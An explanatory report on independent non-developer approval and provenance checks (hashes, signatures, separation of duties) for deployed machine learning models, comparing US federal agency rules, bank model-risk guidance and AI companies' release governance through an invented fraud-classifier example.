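# Non-developer approval and provenance verification for deployed machine learning models

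## What is approved, who counts as a non-developer, and what a hash shows

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer has fitted to data. Many organisations no longer let the people who built a model decide alone whether to use it. Non-developer approval means that someone who took no part in building a model reviews it, approves it for use and can later withdraw it. Provenance verification means checking where a model came from and whether the copy now running is the one the reviewer examined.

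Non-developer approval and provenance verification are of little use without each other. If an official approves a model on Monday, an engineer may still be able to put different weights on the server on Tuesday. Proof that the weights never changed doesn't show that anyone independent examined them. For any model in service, we therefore need to know whether someone independent accepted a version of it, whether that version is the one in service, and whether a developer could have bypassed either check.

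### One model from training to withdrawal

In this invented example, a benefits agency uses a classifier, now at version 7, to help find fraudulent claims. The classifier gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and claims that score above 0.80 go to a human investigator. Version 7 consists of three files: a weights file, a preprocessing file that turns claim forms into the model's numerical inputs, and a configuration file that contains the 0.80 threshold. Ana develops the classifier, Ben reviews it, and Chitra accepts the risk and approves it.

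Ana trains version 7 on past claims and tests it. She then registers it by entering the three files and her test results in a model registry, a database that records each version's files, results and approval status. Ben reads her evidence, runs his own tests and writes down his concerns. Chitra receives the evidence and Ben's comments together and decides whether to accept the version. An approval gate in the deployment process blocks the version until she accepts it.

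After she accepts it, an operations engineer (in many organisations, an automated pipeline) copies the files to the servers, and caseworkers start to see scores. Operations staff and Ben watch for rising error rates and changes in incoming claims. If something goes wrong, Chitra withdraws version 7 and the engineer restores version 6 (a rollback).

Real organisations divide the work in a similar way, but among many more people. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns model building to data scientists and machine learning experts, and deployment to system integrators, operators and others. The monitoring group includes auditors and compliance experts, and senior leadership and the board are responsible for governance. Testing starts as early as design and continues while the model is in use.

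Ben and Chitra have close counterparts in US federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before an agency deploys such a system, a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop it must look over the impact assessment and point out gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, and that person signs. The agency must then watch for changes to the system, and it must safely discontinue any use that does not meet the minimum practices.

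### Three things "the model" can mean

When Chitra says she has approved the model, she might mean the weights file, all three files, or the whole service that caseworkers use. If somebody later edits the configuration file, whether her approval still applies depends on which of these she meant.

Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing the weights Ben tested. If 200 claims a month score above 0.80 and 900 score above 0.60, investigators will open 700 more files a month, each on a claimant the approved version would not have flagged. A check on the weights alone would not detect this change. An edit to the preprocessing file could do more damage. If the edited file treated monthly income as yearly income, the same weights would produce different scores for most claims.

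Checking all three files catches both of those edits but misses a third kind. If someone adds a line to the surrounding software that raises the score of every claim from one district, the weights, preprocessing and configuration all still match what Chitra approved, but the answers are different.

The literature does not agree on the boundary between a model and a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found both terms ambiguous and inconsistently defined, with 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system adds an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. A system prompt, the standing instructions that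 a deployer gives a language model, therefore belongs to the system. They wrote these working definitions for neural networks such as large language models. A fraud classifier may be something simpler, but under the same definitions version 7's weights would be part of the model and its threshold part of the system.

Legal responsibility can depend on that line. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added around the model drew out the behaviour.

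*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, uses "model" more broadly. It counts configuration files, training logs and tokenizers (which cut text into the units a language model processes) among a model's files, along with the weights. The broader usage seems safer for approval, because Ben's tests ran all three files together and his results hold only for that combination. In this report, a *model artifact* is the full set of files that make up a version, and the *served model* is whatever answers requests, together with the settings and software around it. An approval ought to name each file in the artifact and describe the intended service.

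### Independent, or untrained?

"Non-developer" also has two meanings, which people mix up. For approval, it means someone who took no part in building the model under review. Ben qualifies, although he is a statistician who builds models for another department. In everyday speech, it suggests someone without technical training, such as Chitra, who runs the benefits programme and has never trained a model.

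A person can lack technical training and still not be independent of a model's development. Suppose a caseworker cannot write code but spent three months marking past claims as honest or fraudulent so that Ana could train the model on them. Most people would call the caseworker a non-developer, but a caseworker who reviewed version 7 would be reviewing their own work, because those marks are a large part of what it learned.

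Independence matters because of conflicts of interest. Ana has put months into version 7 and wants to see it used, so she may overlook a fault without being dishonest. More training would not help, since she already understands the classifier better than anyone. Technical training matters because a reviewer with no stake in version 7 is of little use if he cannot tell a good test from a bad one. A course can fix a lack of competence, and a transfer to another team can remove a conflict of interest.

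US bank regulators treat these requirements separately. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get changes made. It lists misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models as a possible conflict of interest. The guidance is non-binding and excludes generative AI, but its three conditions fit the benefits agency well enough. Ben could have the expertise and independence but still lack the standing if Ana's director can ignore him.

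Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". It does not list distance from the development team, possibly because the organisation using a system may have bought it from another company. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such obligations apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments now in force.

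As a best practice, NIST's *Audience* (2023), another part of the risk framework, separates the people who build *and use* a model from those who verify and validate it. By that standard, Chitra's department is too close to version 7 to review it, because it wants the savings expected from the classifier. She may still be the right person to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give that job to officials who are accountable for the results of the AI use, and such an official has a reason to read Ben's comments carefully.

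### What a hash, a signature and a provenance record show

Ben can read Ana's test report but not the weights. When Google announced a tool for signing models in 2025, it described a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights". Two weights files that behave very differently look equally meaningless on a screen, so Ben needs another way to tell whether the file on the server is the one he tested.

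A hash can be used to check whether two files are identical. It is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. NIST's Secure Hash Standard specifies algorithms that produce hashes of 160 to 512 bits, however large the file. Any change to the file will, with very high probability, change the hash. No one can feasibly construct a second file to fit a given hash, or find two different files that share one. For a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Ben therefore hashes the three files when he starts his review, and someone hashes the files on the server later. If each pair of hashes matches, the files are identical for every practical purpose.

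Matching hashes show only that two files are identical. If Ana's training data led version 7 to flag disabled claimants unfairly, an exact copy will flag them just as unfairly, and its hash will still match. A mismatch shows that the files differ but not whether the change is harmful, since somebody may have sabotaged the weights or corrected a spelling mistake in a comment.

A hash alone also doesn't show who recorded it, so anyone who can replace both the weights file and its recorded hash can make the two match. A signature links the record to a signer, who computes the signature from the list of hashes using a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. For this reason, CoSAI adds "as attested by identity A" to every claim about a model and tells anyone checking a signature to decide first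 whether they trust A. A valid signature from Ana shows that she vouched for version 7 but is no evidence that Chitra approved it.

Provenance is the record of the data, code and steps that produced a model. For version 7, the record might show that a particular training script, run on claims from particular years, produced a weights file with a particular hash. Rogers and Crisan (2023), in *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, define provenance as recording individual artifacts, what generated them, and which other artifacts depend on them. They also observe that existing tools for tracking provenance tend to prioritize engineers and data scientists over less technical staff, which is a problem if Chitra is supposed to rely on it.

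The value of provenance records is clearest in ordinary software, where the practice is older. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry guidelines for checking that the code an organisation runs is the code it examined. One of its examples is the Codecov attack, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location where users downloaded the real one. Provenance would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build process. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruder compromised the build process itself. This is harder to detect because a compromised process may be able to forge its own records, so SLSA sets stricter security requirements for the build platform. SLSA does not cover code quality, and it does not protect against a producer who deliberately makes malicious closed-source software.

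People can also sign claims about a model's quality. Ana might sign a statement that version 7 caught 85 per cent of known frauds in a test. Her signature shows who made the claim and makes any later change detectable, but the 85 per cent could still be wrong. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that signers who make false claims will be less credible next time.

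CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training ends and before anyone publishes it. If someone alters version 7's weights on Tuesday and Ana registers and signs the files on Wednesday, every later comparison will succeed because it uses the altered weights as the reference. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking it as close as possible to the moment of use. Google adds that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

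### Whether a developer could get round the checks

Hashes and signatures cannot settle this by themselves. If Ana can mark her own version as approved in the registry, or sign with Chitra's key, the records will still look perfect. The usual safeguard is separation of duties. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system on their own, and gives the example that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce this by barring the classifier's developers from ever holding the approver's role, or by applying the rule when an action is taken, such as by requiring two different people to complete a step.

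SLSA lists one such failure, in which a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. A required second reviewer could have caught the change.

Access permissions that appear correct do not prove that nobody bypassed them. In theory, an agency could set its access controls so that the only route to the server is through Chitra. SLSA describes such configurations as "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because organisations grant too much access and make mistakes. It recommends relying on explicit signed evidence about each artifact rather than trusting the settings. The benefits agency therefore has reason to compare version 7's hashes even if its access rules should have prevented anyone from changing the files.

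## Rules for independent approval in US agencies and banks

The benefits agency might have divided the work between Ana, Ben and Chitra by choice, but US federal agencies have less freedom. In April 2025 the White House's budget office gave them a year to have someone other than the developers, like Ben, review any AI with serious consequences for people before an official accepts the risk. Large banks have had similar guidance since 2011, though their regulators loosened it in April 2026.

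### What a federal agency must do before deployment

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets out the federal rules. It requires independent review only for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for consequential decisions. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including detecting fraudulent use of government services, so version 7 would be presumed high-impact if the benefits agency were federal. The classifier's simplicity would not exempt it, because OMB treats no system as too simple to count. Having a human investigator open each flagged claim would not exempt it either, because AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

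The agency could still argue that the score is not a *principal* basis for any decision. OMB accepts that AI can be used in one of the listed areas without its output meeting that standard. For version 7, the argument has some merit if investigators examine each flagged claim from scratch and often clear it, but it fails if a flag alone is enough to suspend a payment.

For a high-impact use, the agency begins with tests that reflect expected real-world results and prepares plans to reduce the risks. Ana can test version 7 directly. If an agency has bought a model and cannot see its code, weights or data, OMB suggests querying the service and observing the answers, or giving the vendor evaluation data and collecting the results. With the second method, the vendor tests its own product, so the first seems preferable where the agency can manage it.

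The agency then writes an impact assessment. It covers the AI's purpose and the benefit the agency expects over its existing process, supported by figures or other analysis. It also covers the data and their fitness for the purpose, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. If version 7's past claims came mostly from certain districts, or if nobody had measured how often the classifier flags disabled claimants, the agency would have to record that here.

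The independent reviewer's comments then go into the assessment file, and the official who accepts the risk must have them when deciding whether to sign. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, a senior official whom OMB makes responsible for ensuring that a process for the independent review exists.

This gives the reviewer limited power. OMB asks him to review the impact assessment but does not require him to run the model, so Ben goes beyond the federal minimum by running his own tests. He also cannot block anything. Chitra could read his comment that version 7 flags disabled claimants twice as often as others and sign anyway. The rule's main effect is probably that she could not claim afterwards that nobody had told her.

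OMB sets no qualifications for the reviewer, and its only test of independence is whether the reviewer worked on the development. Officials who accept risk, such as Chitra, must be trained and accountable, and agencies must appoint them at the lowest appropriate level, but OMB does not bar them from helping to build the model.

The assessment must include requirements for reassessing the AI after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Lowering version 7's threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 would surely qualify, since it more than quadruples the number of claims that go to investigators, but correcting a comment in the preprocessing file would not. Agencies must notice a change before they can judge its significance, and OMB requires monitoring that can detect changes after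 deployment. However, it leaves the method to agencies and does not require them to compare the deployed files with the reviewed ones.

High-impact uses also need trained operators, a fail-safe where practicable, a way for people to give feedback, and timely human review for those who want to appeal. OMB states that the memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not rely on the memorandum itself to demand these safeguards. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on OMB and agency officials.

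### Pilots, waivers and reclassification

An agency that cannot or does not want to complete these steps has several lawful ways to avoid them. One is to run a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limits on scale or duration. It also asks agencies to let people opt in and out of pilots "when possible". That would make little sense for version 7, because the claimants with the most to hide would opt out first.

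A waiver lifts one or more of the requirements for a particular use. The chief AI officer must find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB does not let the officer delegate this decision. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. The agency publishes a summary with the reasons.

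The agency can also decide that the use is not high-impact. If the use is on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, an official sends the chief AI officer written documentation, which OMB can request, and the agency publishes a summary. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time. Unlike a waiver, the decision requires no annual renewal or 30-day report, even though it removes every minimum practice at once and a waiver may remove only the independent review.

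All three routes go through the chief AI officer, whom OMB also makes responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency. An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency uses has a reason to accept a generous reading of "limited scale" or "principal basis". The official who can let version 7 skip Ben's review may share Ana's interest in seeing it used.

An agency without an exemption has to comply or stop using the AI. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses complied.

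### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline. It reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had steps to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

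Among the agencies whose figures FedScoop gave, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired another four high-impact uses or moved them back to a stage before deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. These entries and withdrawals are reasonable evidence that the deadline had some effect, but weaker evidence that the reviews were good. A filled field shows that someone gave an answer, but not how carefully a reviewer looked.

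NASA had one high-impact AI use. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the proper guardrails were in place, but in its updated inventory (the public list of AI uses that each agency must keep), NASA recorded that nobody had completed an independent review and that monitoring protocols were still in progress. If the system was already in service without a waiver, OMB's rule required NASA to stop using it. Because the question about review had a yes-or-no answer, an outsider who knew nothing about the model could at least see that no independent review had been completed.

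The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have corrected mistaken labels. Copilot for Microsoft 365, for example, is an assistant for office software and seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But the changes appeared in inventories that the agencies posted around the deadline, and an agency that wanted to avoid a review would have done the same.

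Energy also had one of the few waivers in use. It waived independent review for a tool that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory use to search documents for lessons from earlier work. In the field for independent review, the department wrote: "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and might indicate how well agencies were managing the risks.

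Other agencies reported some compliance and some unfinished work. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from text. The State Department had retired one high-impact use after a pilot, and gave no information about an appeal process for its other two. The General Services Administration had terminated no uses for non-compliance, but its inventory did not classify uses by risk, so readers could not tell which ones the rules covered.

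The largest gap was at five departments that had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and confirm their identity by searching a database for a biometric match. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's version of the memorandum.

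As of April 2026, OMB's rule had caused agencies to write down whether an independent review took place, and had helped take a few systems out of service. The public record did not show whether a reviewer's comments had changed an official's mind.

### Effective challenge in banks

Bank regulators have a different reason for independent review, which is mainly to stop a bank from harming itself. They define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences from using a model. At least under these rules, a bank's reviewer might worry less than a federal agency's about a lending model that unfairly rejects some applicants but earns a good return.

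In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. Its central idea was effective challenge. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) recounts that the regulators held this to depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". They discussed in detail separate reporting lines for validators, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers.

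On 17 April 2026, the three bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge but changed its three conditions to expertise, independence and standing. Incentives are no longer one of the conditions, although the Federal Reserve still mentions them in its warning about conflicts of interest.

Banks call Ben's work validation, and it has three parts. If version 7 belonged to a bank, he would first check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether Ana's choice of data, inputs and method makes sense for the purpose and whether her tests support it. He would then compare the model's outputs with what happened, for example by counting how many claims scored above 0.80 turned out to be fraudulent. He could not do this for claims scored below 0.80 that nobody investigated. The third part, monitoring, continues for as long as the model is in use.

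How much of this a bank does depends on how much the model matters. Regulators ask about the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of its assumptions, and its materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business it affects. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may just keep it on a list and watch whether it becomes important. This is sensible in principle, since a bank that reviews every model with equal care will probably review none well. But it also lets banks exempt a model from most of the scrutiny by judging it immaterial, which is something like the federal agencies' power to reclassify.

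Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but the Federal Reserve and the other regulators allow exceptions for cases such as an urgent business need. A bank that uses a model early should pay more attention to its limitations, inform the relevant people of them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears and Chitra wants version 7 in service on Monday, but Ben needs three more weeks to validate it. Under the bank guidance, she could run it in one district and tell caseworkers that the review was incomplete while Ben finished. In a federal agency, she would need the chief AI officer to certify a pilot or grant a waiver. The bank process is quicker but easier to abuse, because the guidance sets no deadline for the late validation and does not specify who decides that a need is urgent.

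The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Orrick reads this as a notable shift away from the older guidance on reporting lines and pay. A bank that wanted to merge its development and validation teams could now quote this sentence in support, although the sentence is not an instruction to do so.

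### Who has to follow the bank guidance

The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It now defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. OMB also excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, but it does not exempt a learned model for being simple.

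Even a large bank with a complex model does not have to comply with the guidance. The regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Recent policies may make that power harder to use. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

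Some doubt that banks will feel as free as the wording suggests. SR 11-7 was also called guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites that finding to argue that examiners will keep asking about models whatever the new document is called. If so, a cautious bank will probably keep its validation department, but without the fairly detailed description of examiners' expectations that SR 11-7 provided.

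SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to rely on their general risk management. The American Banker piece accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models, but objects to removing a framework without replacing it. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change, saying it makes room for responsible innovation.

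In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC said that the three regulators would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in May, when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted to know whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future". OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request, though it does list a request for comment on third-party risk.

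Supervision has gone ahead without it. By June, examiners had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC published a framework to help examiners assess "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for all AI. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) says that SR 26-2's principles still cover models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones.

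Under the framework, uses with higher consequences "may warrant" more human oversight and "more independent validation". For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Consequences seem a better guide than complexity to how strong controls should be. SR 26-2's definition of a model would probably exclude the simple agent.

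The OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may support its governance with "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", and may adjust how independent its checks are to suit a use's consequences and rate of change. A bank that deploys a language model therefore has some idea of what an examiner might ask, but no rule requires someone other than the developer to approve the model.

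### Separate the reviewer, or judge the review?

OMB and the bank regulators both want independent review, but they describe it differently.

| | Federal agencies, M-25-21 | Banks, SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory for high-impact AI, unless exempt | Non-binding |
| Test of independence | Reviewer had no part in the development | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Reviewer's expertise | No stated requirement | Enough for a critical and objective challenge |
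| Reviewer's influence | Comments reach the official who accepts the risk | Standing to get changes made |
| Timing | Before the official accepts the risk | Generally before first use, with exceptions such as urgent need |

Neither OMB's rule nor SR 26-2 now requires the separation that SR 11-7 described. Under OMB's rule, Ben could report to Ana's director and still qualify as an independent reviewer, because he did not work on version 7. Under SR 26-2, the same arrangement might raise a conflict of interest, but the bank could argue that his review was still rigorous.

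One reason to separate reporting lines is that pressure from a manager can weaken a review. If Ana's director writes Ben's annual appraisal and has promised ministers that version 7 will start on Friday, Ben can help without falsifying anything, by describing a serious gap as minor or agreeing to look into it after the launch. He may not even notice that he is doing so. Giving Ben a different manager removes much of that pressure before any deadline arrives, which is presumably why the older guidance covered pay as well as reporting lines.

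Separation is also easy to check. An auditor can find out in an afternoon who Ben's manager is. To judge whether his review was rigorous, she would have to understand version 7 fairly well and perhaps repeat some of his tests, and most organisations cannot check every review that way.

An independent reviewer may still be unqualified. OMB's test would accept a payroll officer who has never seen a classifier, provided that she had no part in building the model under review. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators stress that technical knowledge makes useful criticism possible, but in a small organisation the only people with that knowledge may work together under the same manager. Strict separation would then require a less able reviewer or an outside consultant. Review can also become routine. Orrick reports complaints that the old guidance was applied more rigidly than intended, especially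 at community banks, and the OCC clarified in 2025 that these banks did not have to validate their models every year.

The choice depends largely on whether anyone can tell a rigorous review from one that merely looks thorough. If someone can, it makes sense to judge the review and let banks organise themselves as they like. SR 26-2 gives this job mainly to internal audit, at banks that use internal audit for model risk, and auditors may do it well in a large bank with specialist staff. But the regulators have said that they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. They have therefore put less weight on separation, which outsiders can check easily, and also reduced the pressure on banks to prove that their reviews are rigorous. OMB's rule, by contrast, is mandatory and easy to verify but does very little to establish whether the reviewer is competent.

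There is little evidence on whether separate validators work better than embedded ones. The bank regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but neither they nor OMB compares how many faults each kind of validator found. Until someone does, it seems safer to treat separation as a minimum and then ask about expertise and influence, particularly for a system like version 7, where a poor review would harm claimants who have no say in how the agency arranges its staff.

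Influence may be the easiest of these to measure. An agency could record each concern that Ben raises, what Ana's team did about it, and whether Chitra delayed or refused a version as a result. If years of comments changed nothing, that would suggest either that the models were very good or that people were ignoring the comments. The bank regulators mention tracking recommendations and responses as one benefit of adequate documentation. OMB requires only that the reviewer's comments stay in the file and reach the person who signs.

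## Who approves model releases at AI companies

Federal agencies and banks get their rules or guidance on approval from outside, but the companies that build the most capable language models have mostly written their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for the most severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. At all three, people inside the company make the final decision on a release.

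These frameworks leave out much of what Ben would look for in version 7. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, and the company handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. A language model that treated disabled claimants unfairly could pass this kind of review without anyone breaking a rule.

### From the evidence to the decision

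Anthropic gathers its evidence in a risk report, which describes the dangers of every model it has released and of some that only its staff use. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's own experts assess the risks and write the report. They ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment or development that depends on it should go ahead.

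Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, and a report may describe the models as they were up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed for risk, it must publish a separate analysis. A smaller upgrade can go out between reports with only a system card, a document about the model that accompanies its release. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, so someone should still look at the upgrade. But unlike Chitra's approval, which is tied to version 7, the risk report isn't tied to one set of files. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, which saves work but could leave a difference between them unexamined.

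OpenAI has a formal advisory step before the release decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a Critical capability needs such safeguards even during development.

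A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from different parts of OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are enough. It can recommend approving the release, testing further or adding protections, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a companion document about new laws.

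More recently, OpenAI changed who prepares its evidence. In July 2026 it split up the single team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Specialists may well do the work better, but The Next Web objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. The advisory group presumably has to assemble one from several accounts.

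At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases. Google (2026) describes separate reviews for applications built on these models, which is sensible because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, covers severe risks. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Google cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal body approves its safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. That body may be Launch Review. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls its new governance section "thin" and finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

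### Who is independent, and who can overrule

| Person or body | Position | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Runs the company that builds the model | Decides, with the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Employee; may also work on development | Decides, with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Above or outside management | Normally hear afterwards; must approve in one case |
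| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Employees who advise the leadership | Advises |
| OpenAI's leadership | Runs the company that builds the model | Decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Part of the board | Oversees decisions |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Internal | Approves |

A member of OpenAI's advisory group who took no part in building a model would count as a non-developer. It is less clear whether a chief executive would. He may never have worked on the training code, but he is responsible for the company's revenue, and everyone who builds the model works for him. At Anthropic, the experts who write the risk report also work for the chief executive, who then decides whether the report is adequate. The benefits agency would have a similar arrangement if one director managed Ana and Ben and also did Chitra's job.

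Anthropic's policy describes the Responsible Scaling Officer only as "a designated member of staff". It does not require the officer to be independent of development, although that would make the officer's signature a stronger check. OMB's rule, by contrast, requires comments from at least one non-developer.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees set up to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve the risk report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the models that other companies have already released. If either body refused, the company could not go ahead on that argument.

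Somebody has to decide whether the argument about competitors played a major role, and the executives approve the report that sets out the reasoning. They can therefore influence whether the trustees' approval is needed, because a report that relied on the company's own safeguards and mentioned competitors only briefly would not need it. Federal chief AI officers have a similar power when they reclassify a use.

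At OpenAI, the leadership normally approves releases, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. A board can ordinarily overrule the executives it appoints, so the directors could presumably halt a release if they learned of a problem in time.

Employees provide another check at Anthropic. At least 200 of them receive each risk report without redactions, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. Reports can go to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about that officer must also be able to reach a board member. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation. These measures make it harder to approve a misleading risk report quietly, but they do not let an employee hold up a release.

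### What outside assessors may see and publish

An adviser can tell the approver that a release is a mistake, and someone with a veto can block the release. A person with the right to publish can do neither directly, but can tell everyone else. If Ben had that right, Chitra could still deploy version 7, but claimants and journalists would know why he had objected.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors more access to the companies' work and some right to publish their findings, but none of these assessors can stop a release.

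Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

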